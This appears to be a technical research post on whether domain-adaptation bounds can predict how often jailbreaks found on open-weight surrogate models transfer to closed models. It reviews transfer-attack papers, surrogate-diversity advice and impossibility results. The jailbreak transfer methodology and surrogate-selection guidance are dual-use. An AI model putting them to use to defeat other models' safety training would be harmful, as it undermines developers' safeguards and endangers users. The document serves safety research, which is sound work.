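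The transfer exponent doesn't make the bound useful for jailbreaks, though. Hanneke and Kpotufe mostly assume that the best classifier for the source is also the best for the target. Here that would mean that the rule for which prompts jailbreak the surrogate also holds for the target, which is what's in doubt. They note that dropping the assumption adds an unavoidable error term, equal to the extra target error of the source's best classifier. If H contains both models' rules, this term is the disagreement rate.

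### A separate distribution of attacks for each model

The divergence can be nonzero if each model has its own distribution of prompts. Let D_S be the distribution of jailbreaks that a search method finds on the surrogate, and D_T the distribution that the same method would find on the target. The two searches may find quite different prompts, and one could train a classifier to predict which model each prompt came from.

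Putting these distributions directly into the theorem gives a bound that is uninformative about transfer. Every prompt in D_S works on the surrogate and every prompt in D_T works on the target, so the hypothesis "every prompt works" makes no mistakes in either domain, and λ is zero. But the target error then covers only jailbreaks found on the target, and transfer is about whether jailbreaks found on the surrogate also work on the target.

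The definition of the H-divergence gives something more useful. Consider the rule that outputs 1 for exactly those prompts that jailbreak the target, and suppose H contains it. Its output is 1 for every prompt in D_T. For prompts in D_S, its output is 1 as often as they transfer, which is ASR_T. The H-divergence is at least twice the difference between these two shares, so

ASR_T ≥ 1 − ½ d_H(D_S, D_T)

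Suppose the best classifier misattributes 30% of the jailbreaks from each model, which gives a divergence of 0.8. Then at least 60% of the surrogate's jailbreaks must work on the target. This guarantee has no λ term, but it is only a lower bound, so a large divergence doesn't imply poor transfer. If one search found long prompts and the other short ones, a classifier could separate them perfectly even if every prompt worked on both models.

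To measure this divergence, someone would have to sample D_T by attacking the target and collecting the prompts that succeed. With that access, they could test the surrogate's jailbreaks on the target directly. They would also need to know that H contains the target's own rule, which is hard to establish for a closed model. An imperfectly trained classifier also underestimates the divergence, so the calculated floor could be too high.

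Research on image classifiers suggests that differences between models' attack distributions correlate with transfer. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan et al., 2023) studied attacks that make small changes to an image so that a model misclassifies it. It estimated the distribution of such changes for a given image on each of 12 models, then compared these distributions across all 144 pairings of surrogate and target, including each model with itself. Pairs with more similar distributions had higher transfer rates. Architecture was a less reliable guide. For example, attacks transferred well between ConvNeXt and Swin models, although ConvNeXt is built on convolution and Swin on self-attention.

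The study assumed that all the models had the same training data and objective, which is unlikely for an open-weight language model and a closed one from another company. Zheng and colleagues note that measuring the difference between a surrogate and a real target would require permission to query the target. Their measure is not the H-divergence, so the floor above does not follow from it.

### Activations as inputs

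We can also get a divergence from identical prompts by comparing the models' activations, the lists of numbers a language model produces to represent the text at each stage of processing. The same prompts give a different distribution of activations in each model, and we could use the surrogate's distribution as D_S and the target's as D_T. Each prompt's activations would still be labeled by whether the prompt jailbreaks that model.

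The clouds usually lie in different spaces. One model may represent a prompt with 2,000 numbers and another with 8,000, but the classifiers in H must accept inputs from both. Even if the lengths match, the hundredth number in one model has no particular connection to the hundredth in the other. A classifier could probably tell the models apart almost perfectly from such superficial differences, much as Elsahar and Gallé's classifier did when they added a different tag to each domain's reviews. Half the divergence would then be close to 1, so the bound would rule out almost nothing.

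The theorem therefore requires two maps, one for each model, that send both sets of activations into a shared space. The choice of maps matters. At the extreme, Zhao and colleagues point out, sending every input to the same point makes any two distributions identical but destroys the information a classifier needs.

They also give a subtler example, again with points on a line. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, with label 1 in the upper half. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, with label 1 in the lower half. A classifier that outputs 1 between −½ and 1½ is right about every point in both domains, so λ is zero. Shifting the source up by 1 and the target down by 1 makes both fill the interval from 0 to 1. The divergence is then zero, but the labels are reversed, so every classifier is wrong about each point in exactly one domain and λ is 1. For language models, a map that aligned the two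 clouds could similarly place the surrogate's successful jailbreaks on top of prompts that the target refuses.

Zhao and colleagues prove that this kind of problem is unavoidable when the share of inputs with label 1 differs between the domains, even with a separate map for each. For jailbreaks, that share is the ASR. If the maps align the clouds perfectly and the ASRs are 0.9 and 0.3, their formula implies that any classifier's two errors add up to at least 0.15. They acknowledge that their formula doesn't always give the strongest possible limit, and here a direct argument gives a stronger one. If the clouds are identical, a classifier must predict success equally often for both models. That rate can't match both 0.9 and 0.3, so the two errors must add up to at least 0.6. Aligning the clouds therefore reduces the divergence to zero but leaves λ at 0.6 or more.

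Angell and colleagues compare models without needing a shared space. They list the prompts with the most similar activations to each prompt in each model, then measure how much the two models' lists overlap. This works for models of any size, but it measures how similarly the models arrange the same prompts, not how far apart two distributions are, so it can't replace the divergence in the theorem. They also use only harmless prompts, to keep the models' refusal behaviour from affecting the measure, so the result contains no direct information about the labels.

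Both approaches require the target's activations, which the developer of a closed model doesn't normally release. Anyone who can send prompts to the target can sample the distribution of successful attacks, but ordinary replies don't reveal activations.

### Safety training as the source domain

The translation closest to the theorem's original purpose involves only one language model. The source domain is the prompts in its safety training, and the target domain is jailbreak prompts. The classifier h is the model's own behaviour, with 1 for refusing and 0 for complying, and the correct label is whether it should refuse. Since the model should refuse every jailbreak prompt, its error in the target domain is its ASR:

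ASR ≤ error on safety-training prompts + ½ d_HΔH(safety-training prompts, jailbreak prompts) + λ

Here λ could be small if H contains a rule such as "refuse harmful requests however they are worded", which would work well in both domains. A high ASR would then mean that jailbreak prompts differ greatly from those in safety training.

This resembles a well-known explanation of jailbreaks. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) argues that a model learns general abilities from far more varied data than its safety training covers, so some prompts are familiar enough for the model to follow but unlike anything it has learned to refuse. The paper calls this mismatched generalization. It also proposes a second cause, competing objectives, in which training to follow instructions conflicts with training to be safe.

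To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues used 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, and another 317 that both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 had refused when asked directly. Attacks based on the two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the requests evaluated. If the direct requests stand in for safety training, the source error is close to zero, so half the divergence plus λ must be at least about 0.96. This measures how badly the models' refusals carried over, but the theorem holds whichever of the two causes is responsible, so it can't distinguish between them.

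Later work has kept the idea of mismatched generalization. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) describes it as a region of language that the model's general training covers but its safety data doesn't. The paper adds a third weakness, in which the safety data covers a harmful region but has too few examples of it. These domains are regions of text without probabilities attached, so they don't provide a divergence to put in the bound. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives a similar account, in which safety training uses relatively little data and tends to overfit to the patterns in it.

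The bound's terms don't explain why a jailbreak that works on one model also works on another. Applying the bound to the surrogate and the target separately would give an upper limit on each model's ASR, but wouldn't relate one model's ASR to the other's. Transfer might occur because both developers' safety data leave out the same kinds of prompts. The bound has no term for these shared omissions, and outsiders can't measure them if the closed model's developer keeps its safety data private.

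Angell and colleagues also doubt that mismatched generalization is the whole explanation. They take their results on similarity and transfer to suggest a more fundamental flaw in how models represent their inputs. Whatever the cause, a bound on transfer has to describe how the same attack performs on different models. It can do this if we treat the models themselves as the data.

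## What if the models are the data and the attack is the hypothesis?

Ben-David and colleagues' theorem concerns one classifier applied to new data. In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) derived a bound for transfer attacks, where one attack is applied to a new model, by treating the models as the data and the attack as the hypothesis. Their bound is the closest published counterpart of the theorem for transfer attacks, although it covers image classifiers, where an attack is a slightly altered image.

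| In the original theorem | In the reversed version |
|---|---|
| An input, such as an email | A model |
| A hypothesis, such as a spam filter | An attack |
| Error: the share of inputs the hypothesis gets wrong | Failure rate: the share of models the attack doesn't fool |
| Source domain | A distribution of surrogates |
| Target domain | A distribution of possible targets |

R_S(x) is the failure rate of attack x over the surrogates, and R_T(x) is its failure rate over the targets. The paper allows any loss that is higher when the attack does worse, but recording only whether the attack works is enough to follow the argument. For example, a jailbreak that works on 19 of 20 equally likely open-weight models has R_S = 0.05. These rates average one prompt over many models, whereas the ASRs in the previous sections average many prompts on one model.

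Zheng and colleagues reject the assumption that surrogate and target models come from the same distribution. If it held, a sample of models would be evidence about the rest, and ordinary statistics would be enough. In their example, the surrogate is a ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network, and the target is a vision transformer. Both may have learned from the same images, but they differ in architecture and training.

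### The adversarial model discrepancy

The bound starts from an identity:

R_T(x) = R_S(x) + [R_T(x) − R_S(x)]

The attacker can estimate the first term by running the attack on surrogates. The bracket is the transferability gap, and the adversarial model discrepancy is there to limit it. To define the discrepancy, Zheng and colleagues first discard every attack that fails on more than a share r of the surrogates. They then compare how the remaining attacks do on the two groups of models. Their definition covers a whole family of divergences, but the total-variation case is the easiest to read:

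D(r) = the largest value of |R_T(x) − R_S(x)|, over all attacks x with R_S(x) ≤ r

The restriction matters because an attacker has no use for attacks that fail on the surrogates. A prompt that fails on every surrogate and works on every target has a gap of 1, but no attacker would choose it. Raising r allows more attacks, so the discrepancy can't shrink.

The bound here is R_T(x) ≤ R_S(x) + D(r), which holds because no attack's gap can exceed the largest gap. Suppose three jailbreaks each fail on 5% of the surrogates, and they fail on 20%, 50% and 90% of the targets. If these are the only attacks that meet the limit r, the discrepancy is 0.85 and the bound on the failure rate is 0.90 for all three. The bound is exact for the worst jailbreak but far too pessimistic for the best. More importantly, we had to try the jailbreaks on the targets to find the 0.85. When r is zero, only attacks that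 never fail on the surrogates remain, and the discrepancy is the highest failure rate of any of them on the targets, so it already includes what we wanted to predict.

This bound has no λ because, as Zheng and colleagues remark, their discrepancy already includes it implicitly. In the original theorem, the divergence compares only how often classifiers disagree, which requires no labels, so λ is needed to connect those disagreements to the correct answers. The reversed version compares failure rates directly, so the divergence now contains the unknown part.

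Treating the models as data makes the divergence harder to measure than before. A new user's unlabelled emails are easy to collect, and anyone can compare two spam filters on them. Here a target model takes the place of an unlabelled email, and anyone who can run attacks on the target can see whether they work without using the bound.

### The full bound, term by term

An attacker has only a finite set of surrogates, so the final theorem replaces R_S(x) with the average failure on K sampled surrogates and adds terms to pay for the replacement:

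R_T(x) ≤ failure on the sampled surrogates + sharpness + D/c₁ + c₂r + sampling term

Sharpness is how much the attack's failure on the sampled surrogates can rise if the image changes a little more, by up to a distance ρ. An attack with low sharpness works almost as well after any such change, so a slightly different model is less likely to break it. This term has no obvious counterpart for jailbreaks, because text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts, and even replacing one word is a discrete step.

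The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the choice of divergence. For total variation, c₁ can be 1 and c₂ is zero, which gives the simple bound above. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) and chi-squared divergences allow a smaller multiplier on the discrepancy if the multiplier on r is larger. With KL, for example, setting c₂ to 1 reduces the multiplier on the discrepancy to about 0.8.

That trade looks attractive for attacks that do well on the surrogates, since r is then small, but with yes-or-no outcomes it fails for the most successful ones. If an attack works on every surrogate and fails on even 1% of targets, both discrepancies are infinite. The chi-squared version, for example, divides the squared gap by the variance of the outcomes on the surrogates, which is zero for an attack that always works.

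The sampling term covers the risk that the K surrogates are unrepresentative of the distribution they came from. Its main part is

√[ (d/2) × log(1 + γ²/ρ²) / (2(K − 1)) ]

where d is the number of values that make up the image and γ is the size of the largest permitted alteration. In the paper's main experiments, the images have 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, so d is 268,203, and there are 200 surrogates. Even if the neighbourhood is as large as the largest alteration (ρ = γ), the term is about 15, while the failure rate can't exceed 1. A smaller neighbourhood makes it larger still. Reducing it to 0.1 would take more than four million surrogates, all independent draws. The 200 were not independent, since they were successive snapshots of five models during further training.

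So the bound, like Ben-David and colleagues' bound for product reviews, is valid under its assumptions but gives no usable number in the accompanying experiment.

### Diversity in place of a measurement

Because the target models are unavailable, Zheng and colleagues call the terms that depend on those models "intractable" and use the terms only to guide the choice of surrogates. They recommend a diverse set of surrogates, with several kinds of model that have different weaknesses and several different models of each kind.

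This could work because a low overall failure rate limits the failure rate on each kind of surrogate. Suppose the surrogates consist of five kinds in equal numbers, and an attack fails on 2% of them overall. Even if every failure is in one kind, the attack fails on only 10% of that kind. If the target is a typical member of any of the five, its chance of resisting is therefore at most 10%, and the attacker doesn't need to know which kind it is. There is no such guarantee if the target is of a sixth kind.

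The experiments are consistent with this. The researchers attacked 31 image classifiers, which were either convolutional or transformer-like networks and had either normal or adversarial training. Adversarial training uses attacked images to teach a model to resist them. The surrogates at first covered all four combinations of network and training. The researchers then removed each type of surrogate in turn and measured the ASR on targets of the missing type.

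| Type of target | ASR with all surrogate types | ASR without surrogates of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, normal training | 80.3% | 47.8% |
| Transformer-like, normal training | 42.6% | 35.2% |
| Convolutional, adversarial training | 24.9% | 23.7% |
| Transformer-like, adversarial training | 20.2% | 16.6% |

Every type of target became harder to attack when the surrogates included no models of that type, but the loss ranged from 1 to 32 percentage points. Removing only half the surrogates of one type made little difference, as one would expect if covering every type matters more than the number of surrogates. Success also depended heavily on the target, and attacks on adversarially trained models mostly failed even when the surrogates included models of the same type.

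The surrogates' training affected transfer more than their architecture did. Dropping the normally trained surrogates of one architecture usually hurt transfer to normally trained models of the other architecture too, but had little effect on transfer to adversarially trained models. Likewise, dropping adversarially trained surrogates had little effect on transfer to normally trained models. Zheng and colleagues therefore advise attackers with few surrogates to vary the training first. If language models behave the same way, transfer to closed models will be harder to predict, because outsiders usually know little about how developers safety-trained them.

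These ablations test the advice to diversify. They are weaker evidence about the discrepancy, because they vary the mix of surrogates and report success rates without reporting a measured discrepancy for each one. Comparisons with other attacks are also inconclusive. The new method had the highest average ASR, 46.2% against 45.1% for the next best, but it used 200 surrogates and the other attacks in that comparison used five.

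### How well did a measured divergence track transfer?

*BlackboxBench*, the earlier study with the same lead author, comes closer to a direct test. It found more transfer between image classifiers with similar attack distributions. Its measure, Adversarial Divergence, differs from the adversarial model discrepancy, which compares how well the same attacks work on two groups of models. But both are meant to measure only differences in vulnerability between models.

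Zheng and colleagues present the divergences and the transfer rates as two grids, with a cell for each pairing of surrogate and target. They compare the grids by eye and give no correlation coefficient to show how closely they match or how large the errors would be in predicting one grid from the other.

Some of the agreement was also to be expected. Twelve of the 144 pairings match a model with itself, and another 24 match a model with a close relative, such as a larger version of the same network, so they should show low divergence and good transfer. The informative cases are the 108 pairings across families, such as ConvNeXt with Swin.

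In the later experiments, Zheng and colleagues used ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, as their only normally trained surrogate architecture. It worked about as well as a ResNet and a vision transformer together, with attack success rates of 67.6% versus 67.4% on convolutional targets and 29.2% versus 30.5% on transformer-like ones. A single surrogate could therefore replace two if its weaknesses overlap with those of both groups.

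There is reasonable evidence that attacks transfer better between image models with similar vulnerabilities. But the researchers had to attack both models to compute the divergence between them. They suggest that an attacker without access to the target could still use the measure to drop redundant surrogates.

### A single closed target

The reversed bound averages over a distribution of targets, but an attacker or developer often cares about one particular closed model. We can treat that model as a distribution with all its probability on a single point. The surrogate distribution gives no probability to a model with exactly the target's parameters, so the unrestricted divergence between the two distributions is as large as it can be. Total variation is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and KL divergence is infinite.

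These values contain no information about behaviour. Renumbering a neural network's internal units would change the order of its parameters but not its replies. Every attack would transfer perfectly between the two versions, yet the unrestricted divergence would still be at its maximum. Zheng and colleagues similarly note that the unrestricted divergence can overestimate the transferability gap, which is why they look only at failure rates on plausible attacks.

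The restricted version is better, but not by much when there is only one target. (The paper assumes that models have a continuous distribution, which rules out a single point, but the formula for D(r) still makes sense.) If each attack either works on the target or doesn't, R_T(x) can only be 0 or 1. Suppose that one attack with a failure rate of at most 5% on the surrogates fails on the target. Its gap is at least 0.95, so the discrepancy is too, even if a thousand other jailbreaks transfer perfectly. The bound then barely constrains how often any other attack fails on the target.

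Language models reply partly at random, so a jailbreak's failure rate on one target can lie between 0 and 1. This reduces the problem only if every jailbreak that succeeds on the surrogates also succeeds at least sometimes on the target.

Another option is to keep a real distribution of targets, such as all the closed models now in use. That may suit a regulator who wants to know how an open release affects closed models in general. But it doesn't suit the developer of a single closed model, because an attack that works on 60% of closed models may never work on theirs.

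### Assuming the target resembles the surrogates

The divergence disappears if the target comes from the same distribution as the surrogates. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved a bound for this case in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*. They also say the bound extends to targets from a different distribution if one redefines the space of models.

Their bound limits the transferability error, which is how far a given attack's average performance over the whole distribution of models falls short of the best possible attack's. It doesn't give a success rate. If the best possible attack fools only 10% of models, an attack with no transferability error also fools only 10%.

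The bound has two terms. The first measures how flexibly attacks can exploit the particular surrogates in use, and it shrinks with more surrogates or simpler ones. The second also shrinks as the number of surrogates N grows, but it increases if the surrogates depend on one another. Accounting for this dependence is useful because standard results assume independence, and models trained on similar data are rarely independent.

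The bound is again too large to help. Even with fully independent surrogates and a loss between 0 and 1, its second term is at least about √[(18/N) × log(8/δ)], where N is the number of surrogates and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. For the 18 models that Yao and colleagues combined in their largest attacks, and δ = 0.05, this is about 2.25, while the transferability error can't exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take more than 9,000 surrogates.

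Their experiments do support the qualitative advice. They trained 54 small image classifiers as surrogates and used them to attack a larger network, ResNet-18, on three standard image datasets. The attacks' success rose consistently as they added surrogates. ResNet-18 has a different architecture from all the surrogates, so the advice held somewhat outside the assumption of a single distribution. However, it had still learned the same task from the same data.

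A different kind of bound compares gradients. For an image classifier, the gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small change to the image does the most damage. If two models have similar gradients, a change that harms one will tend to harm the other. *TRS* (2021) gives both lower and upper bounds on transfer, and concludes that low gradient similarity guarantees low transfer as long as the models are also smooth, meaning that their gradients don't change abruptly from one image to the next. (When Yao and colleagues summarise this line of work, they have low similarity improving transfer, which is the opposite.)

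A defender wants an upper bound on transfer, and *TRS* uses one to train a group of models together to be smooth and have dissimilar gradients, so that an attack on one is less likely to fool the rest. The defender owns every model in the group and can compute all the gradients. An outsider can't compute a closed model's gradients. Its developer could compare them with those of an open-weight model, but would first need a common way to represent the input, because language models often split text into different units.

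### Twenty-one exchangeable models

With strong enough assumptions, we can get a small, definite number without any divergence, complexity term or gradient. Suppose we choose one jailbreak in advance and test it on 20 open-weight models and one closed model. The models are exchangeable if shuffling them would not change the probability of any pattern of results. Before testing, the closed model is then no more likely than any other to be the one that resists.

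The jailbreak can work on all 20 open models and fail on the closed one only if exactly one of the 21 models resists it. By exchangeability, that model is equally likely to be any of the 21. The chance that the jailbreak works on every open model and fails on the closed one is therefore at most 1/21, or about 4.8%. This bound doesn't require the models to be independent or anyone to query the closed one.

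This figure limits the chance that the jailbreak works on all 20 open models and fails on the closed one. The chance of failure given 20 successes can be higher. If exactly one of the 21 models always resists, the jailbreak works on all 20 open models only when the closed model is the resistant one, so 20 successes would make failure on the closed model certain.

The limit is more useful when many jailbreaks work on all 20 open models. Out of 1,000 candidates, we should expect at most 48 to work on all 20 and fail on the closed model. If about 500 usually work on all 20, then on average at least 90% of those also work on the closed model. If only about 50 do, nearly all of them could fail on it. These figures are averages over possible closed models. All 1,000 jailbreaks are tried on the same one, so if it is unusually resistant, it may block them all.

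The way attackers find jailbreaks also breaks the symmetry. If someone adjusts a prompt until it works on 20 models, they have fitted it to those models but not to the closed one, so the 1/21 no longer applies. To restore it, the attacker would have to develop the prompt on one set of models and then test it on 20 others.

The greater difficulty is that a frontier closed model is probably not exchangeable with open ones. Its developer may have spent more on safety training and can add safeguards outside the model. In *JailBound*, described earlier, attacks succeeded least often against the closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The open models may also be close relatives of one another. If 15 of the 20 are variants of the same Llama model, they probably share weaknesses that an unrelated target lacks. Counting each family as one model would be more accurate, but with five families the limit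 rises from 1/21 to 1/6, and the target still has to be exchangeable with the families.

The result is sensitive to such differences. Suppose exactly one of the 21 models resists, and the closed model is ten times as likely to be that one as any particular open model. The chance that the jailbreak works on every open model but fails on the closed one is then 10/30, or one in three. We can't learn from tests on the 20 open models whether the right multiple is one, ten or a hundred.

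## Can the unknown terms be estimated with no access to the target?

Estimating the unknown terms with no access to the target requires assumptions about it. When both models receive the same prompts, the divergence is zero and the only unknown term is λ, which depends on how often the two models disagree. Studying the surrogate alone can't reveal that rate, because very different targets are consistent with everything an outsider has observed.

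### Two targets that fit the same evidence

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 jailbreaks that all work on an open-weight surrogate and wants to know what share will work on a closed target. The researcher can study the surrogate and every other open-weight model in any depth, but can't prompt the target and has no other information about it.

The target might be an exact copy of the surrogate under a new name. It might also be the same copy behind a filter that blocks these 1,000 prompts. Call these two possible targets the copy and the refuser. Both would be easy to build. The argument then has four steps:

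1. Without target data, an estimate depends only on data from open-weight models, and perhaps on random choices in the calculation.
2. Those data are the same whether the target is the copy or the refuser.
3. The researcher therefore gives the same estimate in both cases.
4. The true ASR_T is 1 for the copy and 0 for the refuser.

If the estimate is e, it is off by 1 − e for the copy and by e for the refuser. The two errors add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more. Choosing the estimate at random doesn't help, because the average errors also add up to at least 1. Always estimating 50% gives the best guarantee, and that estimate does not depend on the surrogate.

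Estimates of λ have the same problem, since λ is 0 for the copy and 1 for the refuser. The argument holds for any number of jailbreaks or surrogates, so adding more of either wouldn't help. A single reply from the target would distinguish the copy from the refuser.

For unselected prompts, this pair of targets produces a smaller worst-case error. If only 30% of the prompts work on the surrogate, ASR_T is 30% for the copy and 0% for a target that refuses everything, so an estimate of 15% is at most 15 points off. The worst case returns to 50 points only if we allow a target that complies with every prompt, which is less plausible.

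The same argument applies to confidence intervals and rankings. A 95% confidence interval for ASR_T must include 1 at least 95% of the time if the target is the copy, and 0 at least 95% of the time if it is the refuser. The researcher computes the same interval in both cases, so at least 90% of the time it must include both 0 and 1, and therefore every possible value of ASR_T. For rankings, suppose only the first 500 jailbreaks work on one target and only the last 500 work on another. A ranking with an AUROC of 0.8 on one target has an AUROC of 0.2 on the other, so no ranking is guaranteed to do better than chance.

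### What the impossibility theorems prove

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove a similar result for a learner with more information. The learner can use any number of labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and must find a classifier whose target error is close to the best in H. They consider three conditions that might make this possible: a small HΔH-divergence, a small λ, and the same labelling rule in both domains (covariate shift).

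A small divergence and a small λ are enough together, but the theorems show that a shared labelling rule can't replace either one. By the theorem about λ, when the VC dimension of H is much smaller than the number of possible inputs, there are source and target distributions with as small a divergence as you like on which every learner can fail. For any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling of the target gives an error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

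The proof uses 2,000 evenly spaced points on a line, assigned alternately to the target and the source. Each classifier in H divides the line at a threshold, so any two of them disagree on an interval. Any interval contains almost equal numbers of source and target points, so the divergence is only 0.002. If every source point is labelled 0, the target points could still be all 0 or all 1. In either case a single labelling rule can cover both domains, because no point belongs to both. Whatever classifier the learner chooses, its target errors under the two labellings add up to 1.

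This theorem is about learning a classifier, but the example also rules out estimating λ, which is 0 under one labelling and almost 1 under the other. The theorem doesn't show that failure is common, because the bad labelling in the proof is chosen to make a given learner fail, and real labels need not be that unfavourable.

For jailbreak prompts, assuming a shared labelling rule amounts to assuming perfect transfer. The assumption is weaker in ordinary domain adaptation, because the source labels may not cover inputs that occur only in the target domain. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) makes a related criticism of Zhao and colleagues' bound, whose labelling-difference term is undefined on such inputs. Jailbreak researchers can run an open-weight surrogate on any prompt, so they lack only the target's labels.

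Even knowing the terms might not be enough to determine the target error. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues describe two tasks in which the best source classifier has the same small source error. If that error is 1%, half the divergence is 0.99 in both tasks, and λ is 0.02 in the first and 0.01 in the second. Yet the classifier gets every target input wrong in the first task and every one right in the second.

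Later results are also discouraging. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions about how the domains are related, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, November 2026) improved the standard bound by removing a term for the lowest achievable source error. The new bound still includes λ, and Stavropoulos notes that estimating λ generally requires target labels.

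### Zero source error and total target error

The example from Zhao and colleagues in which a map shifts two domains onto the same interval shows how a failure can look like a success. A classifier that follows the source labels there has no source error, and the divergence is zero, but it is wrong about every target point. The bound is still correct, with λ equal to 1:

1 ≤ 0 + 0 + 1

A researcher with labelled source points and unlabelled target points would see only the two zeros. If the target labels had been reversed, λ would have been zero too, and the data would have looked the same. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes the same point with a similar example, in which the observed data are consistent with both the highest and the lowest possible target error.

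Zhao and colleagues' example assumes an especially bad map, but they saw a milder version of the problem when they trained networks to recognise handwritten and printed digits while making two datasets hard to tell apart. Accuracy on the target dataset rose quickly for about the first ten iterations, then gradually fell, even as accuracy on the source dataset kept improving.

### When the data determine accuracy

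In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) assume that the source domain, including its labels, and the distribution of target inputs are known exactly. They prove that this information determines the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if the estimator's assumptions allow just one labelling of the target. No single method can therefore work for every kind of shift.

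They illustrate this with two bell curves, but email can also serve as an example. Suppose half of the current users' email is spam, and links appear in 80% of spam and 20% of genuine messages. In a new user's inbox, 32% of messages contain links. What share of the messages in that inbox is spam?

If a message with a link is as likely to be spam as before, which is 80%, and a message without one is spam 20% of the time, then the share of spam is 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.68 × 0.2, or about 39%. If instead spam and genuine messages contain links as often as before, and only the amount of spam has changed, then the share is 20%, because 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A filter that lets everything through therefore has an error of 39% under the first assumption and 20% under the second, and we can't tell from the unlabelled email which is right.

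For jailbreaks, if both models receive the same prompts, each of these two standard assumptions implies that the target responds like the copy, but neither gives any reason to believe that it does.

### Real targets are not arbitrary

The best reply to all this is that closed models resemble open-weight models more than an arbitrary model would. Both are mostly transformers, both learned from much of the same public text, and their developers use similar kinds of safety training. An open-weight model may even have been trained on the closed model's outputs. Rosenfeld and Garg argue more generally that true labels are never the worst case, because if they were, classifiers would score exactly 0% on new data.

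The reply has some merit, because if we were sure that ASR_T was between 20% and 60%, an estimate of 40% would never be off by more than 20 points. But similarity alone doesn't give us that range. The refuser has the same training text, architecture and safety training as the surrogate, and differs only in having a filter. Even if its developer replaced the filter with some extra safety training on the same 1,000 prompts, the two models would still have almost everything in common.

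The claim that nobody chooses the labels adversarially also fits jailbreaks poorly. Developers collect jailbreaks to make them fail, as Anthropic does with its submission programme. When developers train a model against a published jailbreak, they aim for a success rate of 0%. The claim is more convincing for jailbreaks that the developer has never seen.

### Agreement-on-the-line

In image classification, assumptions about how models behave have made estimation possible. If researchers plot many networks' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on new data, the points often lie close to a straight line. (The plot uses a probit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%.) Fitting the line normally requires labels for the new data. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) instead measured how often pairs of networks give the same answer, which requires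 no labels. When accuracy follows a line, agreement follows nearly the same line.

The method fits a line to the agreement between pairs of networks, then uses it to convert each network's accuracy on familiar data into a prediction for the new data. A more accurate version also uses each network's own agreement with the others on the new data. That version's average error was between 0.3 and 2.1 percentage points on seven of the eight datasets where the pattern held, and 3.9 on the eighth. On two datasets where the pattern didn't hold, one of tumour tissue and one of wildlife photographs, the error was about 5 points. Users can anticipate these larger errors, because agreement doesn't follow a line on those datasets either.

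We can apply this to jailbreaks in two ways. The first is to apply it to classifiers that predict which prompts work, treating the surrogate's results as the familiar data. This requires no target data beyond the prompts, which the researcher already has. But the prompts are the same for both models, so each pair of classifiers agrees as often on the target as on the surrogate, and the line is y = x. The method therefore predicts that each classifier will be as accurate on the target as on the surrogate. That prediction is right for the copy and could be completely wrong for the refuser.

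The other way is to treat the language models as the classifiers. Plain harmful requests are the familiar data, jailbreak prompts are the new data, and the correct answer is always to refuse. The more accurate version then needs the closed model's replies to the jailbreak prompts, and anyone who had those could count the refusals directly. Baek and colleagues' method is useful when correct labels are hard to get but a model's answers are easy to get. With jailbreaks, the correct label is already known and the closed model's answers are missing.

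The simpler version needs only a published refusal rate on plain requests from the closed model. A researcher could fit a line that predicts open-weight models' refusal rates on jailbreaks from their refusal rates on plain requests, then apply it to the closed model. This assumes that the closed model falls on the same line. The prediction would also be very sensitive to small differences between models that refuse nearly all plain requests. Suppose the line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −2 on the probit scale. A model that refuses 99% of plain requests would have a predicted ASR of 37%, and one that refuses 99.9% would have a predicted ASR of 14%.

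It is also unclear when to expect a line. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data and irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on new data. An earlier explanation of why agreement predicts accuracy requires the models' confidence to match how often they are right. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), however, agreement ranked performance better on a dataset where confidence was much further off (a rank correlation of 0.979) than on one where it was closer (0.926). It's good that the method can work without that condition, but users then have less to check before relying on it.

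A similar approach works for language models answering questions. *Operadic consistency* (2026) used a consistency score to predict the accuracy of 12 models on four datasets. For each model, it fitted a line to the other 11 and predicted the model's accuracy from its score alone, with an average error of 3.0 points and a maximum of 13.1. The method needed the new model's answers to every dataset's questions, but no labels for that model.

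### Disagreement discrepancy

Rosenfeld and Garg compute their bound by training a critic to agree with a classifier on source data and disagree with it on target data. This requires labelled source data, unlabelled target inputs and the classifier's internal features or output scores. If the classifier is the closed model, outsiders usually can't get the features or scores. If it is a rule for predicting which prompts work, they have everything the method requires, but the resulting bound is useless.

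The discrepancy is zero for every critic because the source and target prompts are the same, and a critic can't both agree and disagree with the classifier on the same prompts. The classifier "every prompt works" makes no mistakes on the 1,000 selected jailbreaks. With 1,000 prompts on each side and a 1% chance that the bound fails, the sampling term is about 0.11. The method would therefore give a lower bound of 89% on the share of jailbreaks that work on the target, even if the target is the refuser and none of them do.

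The refuser violates the theorem's assumption of a single labelling rule, so it doesn't show that the theorem is wrong. In the version from Mishra and Liu that restores λ, λ would be 1, so the bound would hold but rule nothing out.

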